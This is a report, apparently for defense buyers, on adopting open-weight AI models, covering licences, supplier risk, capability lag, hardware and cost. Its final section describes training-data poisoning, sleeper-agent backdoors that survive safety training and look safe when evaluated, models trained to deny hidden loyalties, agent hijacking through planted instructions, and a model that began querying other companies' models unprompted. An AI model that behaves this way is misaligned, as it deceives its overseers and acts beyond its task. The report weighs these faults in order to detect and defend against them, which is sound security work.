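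| Mistral Large 2 (research licence) | Research only, without a further agreement | Allowed for research | Allowed on the same terms | On breach |
| Beam (Apache 2.0, as announced) | Allowed if lawful | Allowed | Allowed with the licence and notices | Irrevocable while the user meets the conditions |

Meta's Llama 3.2 licence sets Llama's naming and notice rules and requires users to follow the acceptable use policy. Meta's Llama 3 licence incorporates the policy by reference, in a clause that ConductAtlas reproduces. A forbidden use therefore breaches the licence, and the user can lose the right to run the model.

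Some newer licences restrict the companies that host a model. Meta lets users fine-tune its latest open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, for free. But a business must sign a separate agreement with Meta before selling online access to the model if it and its affiliates had more than $20 million in combined revenue over the past year, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, set a similar $20 million threshold in the licence for its Kimi K3 model but exempts finished products in which the model only powers particular features, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*.

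A ministry could run Muse Spark Open on its own servers without asking Meta, but a large cloud company offering it as a service would probably need Meta's agreement. A ministry using that service would then depend on a contract between Meta and the cloud company. Financial Express describes only the commercial terms, so a ministry's lawyers would also have to check whether Meta carried over Llama's military ban.

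### What a licence can do after the download

Meta's response to the Chinese military research showed how little a developer can do about a copy of its model that someone else holds. According to GZERO Media, Meta said the researchers had violated its terms and that it had taken action against them, but it did not specify what action.

A licence has much more force against a company that does business openly. If Meta ended Lockheed Martin's permission and Lockheed kept using the model, it would face a lawsuit in American courts and awkward questions from its customers. Its lawyers would probably tell its engineers to stop. Cloud hosts would be just as cautious. A ministry that relies on contractors is therefore exposed to the licence even if it never signs anything.

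The US government is better protected. Under section 1498 of Title 28 of the US Code, a copyright owner whose work the government infringes can sue it only for money, in the Court of Federal Claims. The same rule covers contractors acting with the government's authorization and consent. Meta could therefore seek money, but not a copyright injunction ordering the Pentagon to stop running a Llama model. Copyright may not protect weights at all, because a training program calculates them rather than a human author, but courts have not settled the question. Other governments' protection depends on their own law.

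The licence of a model the Pentagon already holds is a fairly weak constraint on it. A developer that objects to a ministry's conduct would do better to refuse it help and either release the next model on stricter terms or keep it closed.

### Who will go on releasing weights

In April 2026 Meta replaced the Llama line with Muse Spark, which it kept proprietary for reasons that had little to do with defense. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters (roughly, weights), under Apache 2.0. It trained Glimmer by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, in this case Muse Spark (Constellation Research, *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*). A ministry that had built on Llama 4 in April 2025 waited sixteen months for the next open model in Meta's main line, which was much smaller than Llama 4.

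On October 15, 2026, Meta released an open-weight version of Muse Spark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time. Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training before release and that Meta said it met the thresholds in the company's internal risk framework. The extra training may leave a ministry with more refusals to find and remove.

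By then Meta had a stronger system, Muse Wonder, which it keeps closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally does not release its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that advanced AI should not be concentrated in a few companies, according to The Standard's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Wang's statement is the better guide for a buyer, and it suggests that a ministry relying on Meta will get models less capable than the company's best, released when it suits Meta.

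OpenAI has released open-weight language models far less often. Its last before gpt-oss was GPT-2, in 2019. Fourteen months after gpt-oss was released, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) still names it as OpenAI's entry among open models. A ministry can use gpt-oss for as long as it likes, but OpenAI's business depends on selling access to closed models, so the ministry has little basis for planning around a successor.

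Nvidia has a steadier incentive to release open models because it sells chips. Forlini reports that its Nemotron was the most used US open model on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. Nvidia also backs Reflection, a startup that has built its whole business on open-weight models. Former Google DeepMind researchers Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou founded it in March 2024. Other US suppliers include Google and Thinking Machines Lab, whose first model, Inkling, appeared in July 2026.

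### Reflection and the Energy Department

Reflection signed up government customers before it had released an advanced model. In May 2026 it joined the Pentagon's agreements for classified networks and became the AI model provider for the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories under a federal research program called the Genesis Mission. According to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*, Reflection supplies models that the department can customize for its own data, and it gets to use the department's computers as the program brings them into use. Laskin compared research on a closed model to rocket science in which "you only get to look at the rocket". He has a commercial interest in that argument, but scientists who want to change a model's internal workings do need its weights.

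Both departments therefore chose a supplier whose product they could not yet test. They may have wanted to help create an American source of open weights, much as defense ministries sometimes fund a second maker of a critical part. They risked the model being late or poor.

Reflection announced Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, on October 5, 2026, and released the weights on October 16. On Reflection's own tests, Beam scored about as well as GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that its successor had already overtaken. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, describes what Reflection published with the weights: smaller versions that need less memory, templates for fine-tuning, settings for popular software that runs models, and tools that measure how a user's changes affect Beam's abilities and safety guardrails. Those tools should help a ministry that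 plans to retrain the model check whether it has damaged either.

Reflection had also promised to publish a technical report with safety results alongside the weights, but Deutscher's account of the release doesn't list one among the technical resources. Help Net Security reported that when Beam had web access in training, it began to search for other companies' language models and send them queries, although its browsing skills had grown during a phase with no browsing tasks. A ministry should therefore see the safety results, or run equivalent tests itself, before it connects Beam to anything important.

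### Why companies give weights away

Releasing weights can spread a model further than its developer could on its own. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own machines, which helps Moonshot compete with US labs that have more computers. Moonshot and Meta both want their models widely used, but the thresholds in their licences let them keep a claim on the large hosts that would profit from that use.

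Fortune (2026) suggests that Meta returned to open models partly to regain momentum after its recent systems fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and to reassure investors. A company that is behind gains attention by releasing weights and gives up relatively little, since customers who want the best closed model would probably have gone elsewhere. If this is right, Meta could become less open as its models improve, and its decision to keep Muse Wonder closed is consistent with that. Meta also has a reason to stay on good terms with the Pentagon, because it is developing wearable equipment for soldiers with Anduril.

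Reflection argues that customers can only own AI that is open, a view that Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, attributes to Laskin. This appeals to ministries, but Reflection collects no fee from those who download Beam under Apache 2.0, so it has to earn its money from customization, support and government partnerships. It has also signed computing deals worth about $7.3 billion with SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius. Commitments of that size may one day put it under pressure to charge for its best model or close it.

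However, the US government has a reason to keep Reflection going as long as it treats American open weights as a tool of foreign policy. Business Standard reports that Reflection was part of a US-brokered deal to build sovereign AI in South Korea, and that officials plan more such exports to limit the spread of Chinese models.

A ministry that adopts both Beam and Nemotron would nominally have two suppliers, but Nvidia makes Nemotron, has invested in Beam's developer and sells most of the chips that run both models. A dispute over price or chip supply could affect both at once. Mistral, which recently released the trillion-parameter model Large 4, is less tied to Nvidia's interest in models.

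### Chinese models under US defense rules

Chinese developers have released many of the most popular open-weight models. Forlini found that the leading open models on OpenRouter came from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, Tencent and Nvidia, of which only Nvidia is American. Rankings by commercial use are a poor measure of military value, but they suggest how much choice a ministry gives up by excluding Chinese models.

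The US National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 directs the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, from its systems, and bars contractors from using that AI on defense contracts. The act also covers other developers with ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea but doesn't name them, so a contractor has to look into a developer's ownership and check the developer against the government's lists of restricted companies.

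In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies. Since June 30, 2026, the department may not sign contracts with listed companies, and from June 30, 2027, it may not buy their products through other suppliers either. These rules were written for purchases, and a free download may not count as one, but an integrator that sold the Pentagon a system built on a Tencent model would still be taking a considerable legal risk. Z.ai is on a different list, the Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits what American firms may export to a company but does not in itself forbid anyone to use its models.

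American rules on Chinese models may tighten. Thorbecke, in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI*, reports that after Kimi K3 appeared, US officials accused Chinese firms of stealing intellectual property through distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes a debate in Silicon Valley about banning Chinese open models altogether. Allied ministries can set their own rules, but contractors that also work for the Pentagon will tend to follow the American ones. Buyers also have to check which model a product is based on, because an American company can fine-tune a Chinese model and sell it under a new name.

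### Questions to answer before committing

As with an aircraft's technical data, a ministry's leverage is likely to be greatest before it commits to a supplier, so it should settle these questions while it can still choose another model:

- Which licence applies to this exact version? Meta, Mistral and Nvidia have all used different terms at different times, so the ministry should keep a dated copy of the licence with the weights.
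- Who has permission? The integrator, the cloud host and any allied forces that will share the system need it as well as the ministry.
- May the ministry train refusals out of the model? If the licence protects safety measures or guardrails, the ministry should get the developer's written consent or prepare a replacement that it can defend.
- What happens if permission ends? Where the licence requires deletion, the ministry can ask for a term that lets it keep using any version already in service.
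- Who will repair the system, and who keeps the fine-tuned weights? Apache 2.0 makes nobody responsible for faults, so the contract with the integrator has to do so.
- What did the developer build the model from? A written statement should identify any base model and any other model whose outputs went into training, so that the ministry can check them against the rules on Chinese AI.
- Could the ministry manage for two years without a new release? Meta's users had to wait for sixteen months, and Reflection has released only one model. A ministry that keeps its own training examples and tests in a form that works with a second model can move to another supplier without starting again.

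## Comparing capability and hardware needs

Once its lawyers have accepted an open-weight model, a ministry still has to work out how much capability it would give up by using that model and whether its computers can run it. Most published estimates of the capability gap compare the world's best open-weight model with the best closed one. Chinese developers make the strongest open-weight models, so these estimates understate the gap for a ministry that cannot use Chinese models.

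### How testers measure the gap

An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as well. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scores 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5. In May 2026 Epoch estimated that the most capable open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months, or eight points, since January. In October 2025 it had estimated three months and about seven points. The difference is too small to call a trend because the scores are uncertain. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6 a range of roughly 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

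A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), yaroslavvb applied the same method to an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open and closed models on cyber skills only. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimated that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the best closed models. On 70 short tasks, from beginner's exercises to work for someone with ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested the models in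 a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI considers the network test weaker evidence because it has few such networks and they lack active defenders.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap narrowed on its tests. But in October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capability at six to seven months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their figures can't be read as a trend, but together they give little reason to plan on the gap closing.

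The broadest recent comparison is Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which moved to version 4.3 in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that version with 53. The top open-weight models were GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, followed by GLM-5.3 Flash with 42, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 with 40 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 36. All five open-weight models are Chinese. Scores from different versions of the index cannot be compared, so Kimi K2.6's score of 54 in May does not place it above GPT-6 Astra.

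### The lag for a permitted model

According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the top ten open-weight models on the index in April 2026 all came from Chinese labs. A ministry that excludes all ten should apply the same method to the best models that remain. The table applies it to four American models, comparing each with a closed model on a single scale.

| Permitted model | Weights released | Closed model at about the same level | Lag at release |
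|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | o3-mini, January 2025 (Epoch's index) | At least 6 months |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | About June 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 (Artificial Analysis) | More than 6 months |
| Beam (Reflection), if it equals GLM-5.2 | October 2026 | GPT-5.4, March 2026 (Artificial Analysis, version 4.1) | About 7 months |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta), if it equals April's Muse Spark | October 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (Epoch's index) | About 8 months |

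The estimates for gpt-oss and Nemotron are based on outside testing. Artificial Analysis scored Nemotron 3 Ultra at 48 on its index, the best result for a US open-weight model at the time, and Kimi K2.6 at 54. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 48 on what appears to be the same version of the index.

The estimates for Beam and Muse Spark Open are less certain. The estimate for Beam still relies on Reflection's own claim, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026), that Beam equals GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests. Meta had improved the closed Muse Spark since April, so the lag is shorter if the open version includes those improvements. Extra safety training could also have changed the open version's scores.

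It is therefore reasonable to plan for a lag of six to eight months behind closed models, compared with Epoch's estimate of four months for open-weight models in general. A ministry willing to run Chinese weights on an isolated network could bring the lag closer to four months, but inspection would be harder.

The lag also grows the longer a ministry keeps a model after its release. A ministry still running gpt-oss-120b in October 2026 was using a model whose score closed labs had reached at least 20 months earlier. If a ministry replaces its model every 18 months, that schedule will matter more than the gap at download.

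### How much memory a model needs

The memory a model occupies depends on how many parameters it has and how precisely the computer stores each one. Dividing by eight turns bits into bytes:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 120 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each needs 120 × 4 ÷ 8 = 60 GB of memory for its weights. Mistral Large 4, with 1.05 trillion parameters, needs 525 GB at the same precision. At 16 bits, a common precision for training, the weights of both models take up four times as much memory.

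Storing a model's weights at 4 bits means rounding them, a process called quantization. The loss in capability can be surprisingly small. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* gives Nemotron 3 Ultra a score of 48.2 at full precision and 47.7 in the 4-bit format that Nvidia recommends. This result covers only one model on one index, so a ministry should repeat the check on its own tasks.

| Model | Parameters | At 4 bits | At 16 bits | Smallest likely host |
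|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 10 GB | 40 GB | Laptop |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 60 GB | 240 GB | Vehicle computer with one 80 GB chip |
| Inkling Small | 276 billion | 138 GB | 552 GB | Command post or small ship |
| Beam | 501 billion | About 250 GB | About 1,000 GB | Ship's server |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 408 GB | 1,632 GB | Ship's server |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | 2,100 GB | Large ship's server or data center |

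These figures are minimums. The computer also needs working memory for the text the model is processing, and the amount grows with the length of the documents and the number of people using the model at once. Files can also be larger than the formula predicts, because developers often leave some parts of a model at higher precision. Willison (2025) describes a version of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking that takes up 658 GB, although the formula gives 500 GB at 4 bits.

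Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text. Beam uses 23 billion at a time, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*. This makes it faster and cheaper to run, but the computer still has to hold all its parameters in memory because the next piece may use different ones.

A smaller, well-made model can greatly reduce hardware needs. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling scored 41 when it came out, and that two weeks later Inkling Small scored 40 with less than a third of the parameters. At 4 bits, Inkling Small needs 138 GB, while Inkling needs nearly 490 GB. Google's Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters and needs about 16 GB, scored 39 on the test where the much larger but older gpt-oss-120b scored 33.

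### From the laptop to the data center

A soldier's laptop can run a model of about 20 billion parameters. EdgeRunner AI, which sells such systems to the US military, timed gpt-oss-20b on ordinary machines. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) reports speeds of 23 tokens (fragments of text) a second on a MacBook Air, 95 on a high-end MacBook Pro and 262 on a desktop graphics card, compared with 155 for OpenAI's online GPT-5 service.

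The company also estimated that a typical question comes with about 10,900 tokens of documents and earlier conversation and produces about 2,600 tokens of reasoning and answer. At the measured speeds, the MacBook Air would take nearly two and a half minutes, the MacBook Pro about 34 seconds and the graphics card about 11 seconds. All three times may be acceptable for a question about a repair manual, but two and a half minutes is a long time under fire, and the calculation also drains the laptop's battery.

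A vehicle can carry a heavier computer and power it from the engine. gpt-oss-120b fits on one 80 GB chip with some room for working memory, so heat, vibration and competition for electrical power limit the design more than the model's size does.

A ship has room for a server, power to cool it and a crew that can share it. Eight 80 GB chips provide 640 GB of memory, enough for Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits with 115 GB to spare. The ship's operator has to plan for spare parts, since a broken chip at sea can take the largest models out of service. A single user can manage with less specialized equipment. Willison relays an engineer's demonstration of Kimi K2 Thinking on two desktop Macs with 512 GB each, at about 15 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read but slow for long reasoning. According to The Decoder, Inkling averages 25,000 output tokens per task on the Artificial Analysis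 index and GLM-5.2 averages 43,000. At 15 tokens a second, those tasks would take 28 and 48 minutes.

A data center can run the largest models at higher precision and serve thousands of users, but those users need a working connection to it, as they would with a closed model. Holding the weights in a national data center therefore gives a ministry control over the supplier but doesn't help a unit that has lost its connection.

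### What it costs to run

Prices on commercial clouds suggest open-weight models can be much cheaper. In AISI's simulated networks, a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Artificial Analysis found that GLM-5.3 Flash, at $0.25 per task, had the same score as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, at $1.40 per task.

Open-weight models don't always have the advantage. OpenAI's small closed model GPT-5.6 Luna scored 38 at $0.18 a task, and most of the models offering the best score for the money were OpenAI's. A model with a low price per token can also cost more overall if it uses more tokens or fails and has to start again. The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America’s Most Powerful Open-Weight AI* cites a study of 6,800 tasks in which lower-priced models cost more on a third of the tasks.

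A ministry that runs a model on its own machines pays to buy, power and staff the server whether or not anyone is using it, so cloud prices don't reflect its costs. A busy data center spreads those costs over many answers, while a ship's server may sit idle for most of the day. The navy is then paying to have the model available when it is needed.

FitzGerald and colleagues argue that a model on a user's existing laptop has no extra cost per use. They estimate that the same work through GPT-5's online service would cost $249 a year for a user who asks 25 questions each working day, and $6,273 for a user who instead gives the model 25 multi-step research tasks a day. A system that checks a stream of data every minute, day and night, would cost $14,454.

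The saving on ordinary questions is too small to justify a new laptop by itself. The saving on heavier uses is large, but a cheap laptop cannot keep up with them. At EdgeRunner's speeds, the MacBook Air would take about 93 seconds to process each minute of monitoring. The 25 daily research tasks would take the MacBook Air more than 18 hours and the MacBook Pro about four, although software can shorten these times by reusing text it has already processed. The cost comparison also doesn't account for multi-step work that GPT-5 can finish but a 20-billion-parameter model may not.

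### Testing the case for a model at the front

Sherman Williams, a Navy veteran whose firm invests in military AI startups, argues for local models in Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*. He says a model "85% as capable" that runs on a cut-off or unreliable network "beats GPT-5 in a data center you can't reach". He concedes that no startup will beat the leading models on reasoning tests, and he gives no measurement to support the 85 percent figure.

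If the data center is out of reach and the task cannot wait, he is plainly right. An intermittent link is the harder case. Suppose the remote model is worth 1 when the unit can reach it and 0 when it cannot, while the local model is always worth 0.85. If the unit can have only one, the local model is the better choice when the link works less than 85 percent of the time. If it can have both, it can use the remote model and switch to the local one when the link is down. With a link that works 90 percent of the time, the remote model alone is worth 0.90 on average, the local model alone 0.85, and the pair 0.985. On these assumptions, local weights are worth having even where connections are good, mainly as a reserve.

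The calculation assumes that a weaker answer is always better than none, which is false if people act on wrong answers. On a generous reading, Williams's figure means that the model is right 85 percent of the time. The unit would then be better off without the model if a wrong answer does more than about 5.7 times as much harm as a right one does good. A medic who has lost the link still has training and a printed manual, so the local model has to improve on those.

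EdgeRunner compared its military version of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-5 on four sets of questions, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Its model won three of the twelve comparisons, tied seven and lost two, one of them in combat medicine at the highest effort. The ties are weak evidence of equality because some sets were small. In cyber operations, which had 142 questions, EdgeRunner's model made 39 percent more errors at medium effort, and the difference was still within the margin of error. EdgeRunner used AI to help write most of the questions from military documents and keeps them secret, though US military personnel and civil servants can ask to audit them. The results make it plausible that a model running on a laptop can answer questions about doctrine as well as GPT-5 did in 2025, but they are much weaker evidence that it can plan an operation as well.

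Adversaries do threaten the link to the cloud, and Defense One cites Iran's targeting of an Amazon data center in Bahrain as an example. It also reports that OpenAI's agreement for classified networks limits its models to the cloud. OpenAI presents this limit as a safeguard, because weapons and sensors need a model on board. Under that contract, a unit cannot carry even a small OpenAI model to the front. For work at the edge of the network, a ministry may therefore have to choose between an open-weight model and a specialized military product, because the best closed models are unavailable at any price.

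Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card lag further behind. Epoch found in August 2025 that they match the performance of the leading models within a year. Excluding Chinese models could lengthen that lag. Ministries that want a model in every vehicle can expect it to perform no better than last year's best closed model, before any gain from training it on military material.

### Where a few months matter

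A lag of six or eight months does little harm when the task stays the same and someone can check the result. Summarizing a report, translating a form and finding the right page of a maintenance manual all qualify, because the user has the source text and the work does not get harder when a lab releases a better model. Once a model does the work well enough, the ministry gains more from speed and reliability than from a newer version.

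Tests of office work give similar results. Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6 Astra at 68.5 percent and GLM-5.3 at 62.2 percent on 657 business tasks that require moving between several applications, with partial credit for unfinished work. Even Astra completed every objective without breaking a rule on only 41.6 percent of the tasks, so a ministry would need people to check either model's work.

Questions that the model must answer from memory are riskier. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis scored leading models on a test that rewards correct facts and penalizes invented ones. Three Chinese open-weight models scored between -10 and +6, and three closed models scored between +20 and +33. A maintenance assistant should therefore look up part numbers in a document, and an intelligence analyst should be wary of any fact that the model cannot source.

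Cyber operations are different because the opponent's tools improve too. A defender whose model finds a flaw a month after the attacker does is too late, even if that model would have looked excellent a year earlier. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Defenders in that position have only the days between the fix becoming public and the update reaching users to respond.

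Cyber skills also improve in jumps. Some of the largest AISI has seen came in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AISI cautions that its estimate of four to seven months does not predict when open-weight models will match these two. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a later joint test by AISI and its US counterpart but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks.

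A ministry limited to permitted models may be even further behind. If Beam matched GLM-5.2 at cyber work as well as at reasoning, which Reflection has not claimed, AISI's results would put the release of its weights eight to eleven months after the release of closed models with the same ability. A cyber command therefore has good reason to keep paying for the strongest closed model it can get, even if the rest of the ministry runs its own models.

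## Checking a downloaded model for hidden faults

A model that does well on capability tests may still have faults that those tests miss. Someone may have altered the files after the developer published them, or poisoned the training data by adding text meant to teach the model harmful behavior. An outsider or the developer may have planted a backdoor, which stays hidden until a certain input (the trigger) appears. The model's everyday output may also be skewed or insecure, such as a government's propaganda or code that an attacker can exploit. A ministry can check the files first, then the model's behavior and internals, and keep monitoring it once it is in service.

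### How little poison is enough

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, which outsiders can manipulate. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

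In the tests, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden fault in models of every size, though 100 were not. The number needed did not grow with model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning tests on existing models, including OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. A ministry should therefore guard its own fine-tuning data whether its model is open or closed.

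Producing gibberish is an easy behavior to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers do before release. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Muse Spark Open is also more than 60 times larger than the largest model they trained, so applying the result to it is extrapolation.

Older work gives some reason to expect backdoors to survive safety training. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. The trigger could be as ordinary as the current year in the model's instructions, according to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026). Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training against unsafe behavior sometimes taught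 the models to recognize their triggers better, so they looked safe in evaluation. But Hubinger's team planted its backdoors after the main training, so nobody has yet shown the whole process, from a few poisoned web pages to a harmful finished model.

### Checking the files before loading them

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one of the model's weights changes the hash. A hash alone proves little if it sits on the same website as the file, because an attacker who replaced one could replace both. A signature is the developer's cryptographic mark on the hash, which anyone can check with the developer's public key. If both match, the ministry has exactly the file that the holder of the key signed. These checks catch a swapped or damaged file but miss any fault that the model had before the developer signed it.

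Each hash covers one exact version. Rounding the weights to 4 bits produces new files with new hashes. A ministry should verify the original and do the rounding itself, or use a rounded version that the developer has signed.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a further precaution taken by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. CAISI's testers first reproduced the developer's published scores on two tests to rule out errors in their own setup. This check would probably catch a badly damaged copy, but it would miss a backdoor.

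Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that an attacker can hide malware in model files or their metadata, so that simply loading the model runs the malware. Some older formats, such as Python's pickle, allow this because they can store instructions along with the weights. Newer ones such as safetensors store only the weights and a plain description of them. The ministry should insist on a format like safetensors, run ordinary malware scanners over everything else in the package, and first load the model on an isolated machine. Some models also need the developer's own code to run, and programmers have to review that code separately. None of these checks will catch a backdoor in the weights, because it contains no program to find.

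### Testing behavior

CAISI has published behavioral tests of several Chinese models. US rules keep some of these models out of the Pentagon, but allied ministries may still consider them. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports on agent hijacking, in which instructions planted in a model's working material divert it from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on leading US models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models.

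Hijacking is probably the most serious of these faults for a ministry, because an adversary who gets one document into a staff officer's inbox might redirect any agent that reads it. Nine months later, CAISI got a much better result from another Chinese developer's model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It tried the best of 31 public hijacking attacks through emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. When CAISI's software kept refining the attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones. A developer's nationality is an imperfect guide to this fault, so each new model needs its own test.

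DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models. Results can depend heavily on the language of the test. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English. An intelligence unit that works in Chinese would encounter much more slant than an English test had shown.

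Whether a behavior counts as a fault can depend on the buyer. A cyber command might want a model that helps with offensive operations, but an office help desk would not. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved building working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 also helped with offensive operations without objection.

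CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which promotes American AI. When CAISI published its results on DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Allied ministries therefore have a reason to repeat CAISI's tests, and they can do so because the weights are public. Developers' own figures are no more reliable. DeepSeek reported that its V4 Pro performed about as well as models released two months earlier, but CAISI found that it performed like one released eight months earlier. A ministry should also test the copy it will use, because CAISI warns that a developer's online service may give different results.

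CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 does not report a search for backdoors, and ordinary test questions are unlikely to contain a trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) shows how hard it is to find a trigger through conversation alone. Testers tried two methods on six open-weight models with planted backdoors: feeding each answer back to the model as the next prompt, and repeating one prompt many times. The first method found a trigger in 2.16 percent of attempts and the second in 0.83 percent, and neither found one in one of the six models. On clean models, the first method raised two false alarms in 1,185 attempts and the second none in 1,200. At the first method's average false-alarm rate, 200 attempts on a clean model would have more than a one-in-four chance of raising at least one false alarm.

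For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and to deny it when asked. The most effective auditing tools used other AI models to generate diverse prompts. Success varied greatly with how the behavior was trained, and models trained more thoroughly not to confess were harder to audit. A real adversary could choose the training method that made the behavior hardest to detect.

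### Examining the model's internals

Someone who has a model's weights can run tests that aren't possible through conversation alone. Microsoft's researchers found that backdoored models tend to memorize the training examples that created the backdoor, so their scanner first prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then tries pieces of those fragments as possible triggers, checking whether the model focuses on the suspected phrase almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and whether its output becomes unusually predictable. The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it can set off the backdoor.

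The scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Thirteen is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of clearing all 13. The scanner is less reliable when a trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure code. Microsoft tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, which excludes even gpt-oss-20b, a model small enough to run on a laptop.

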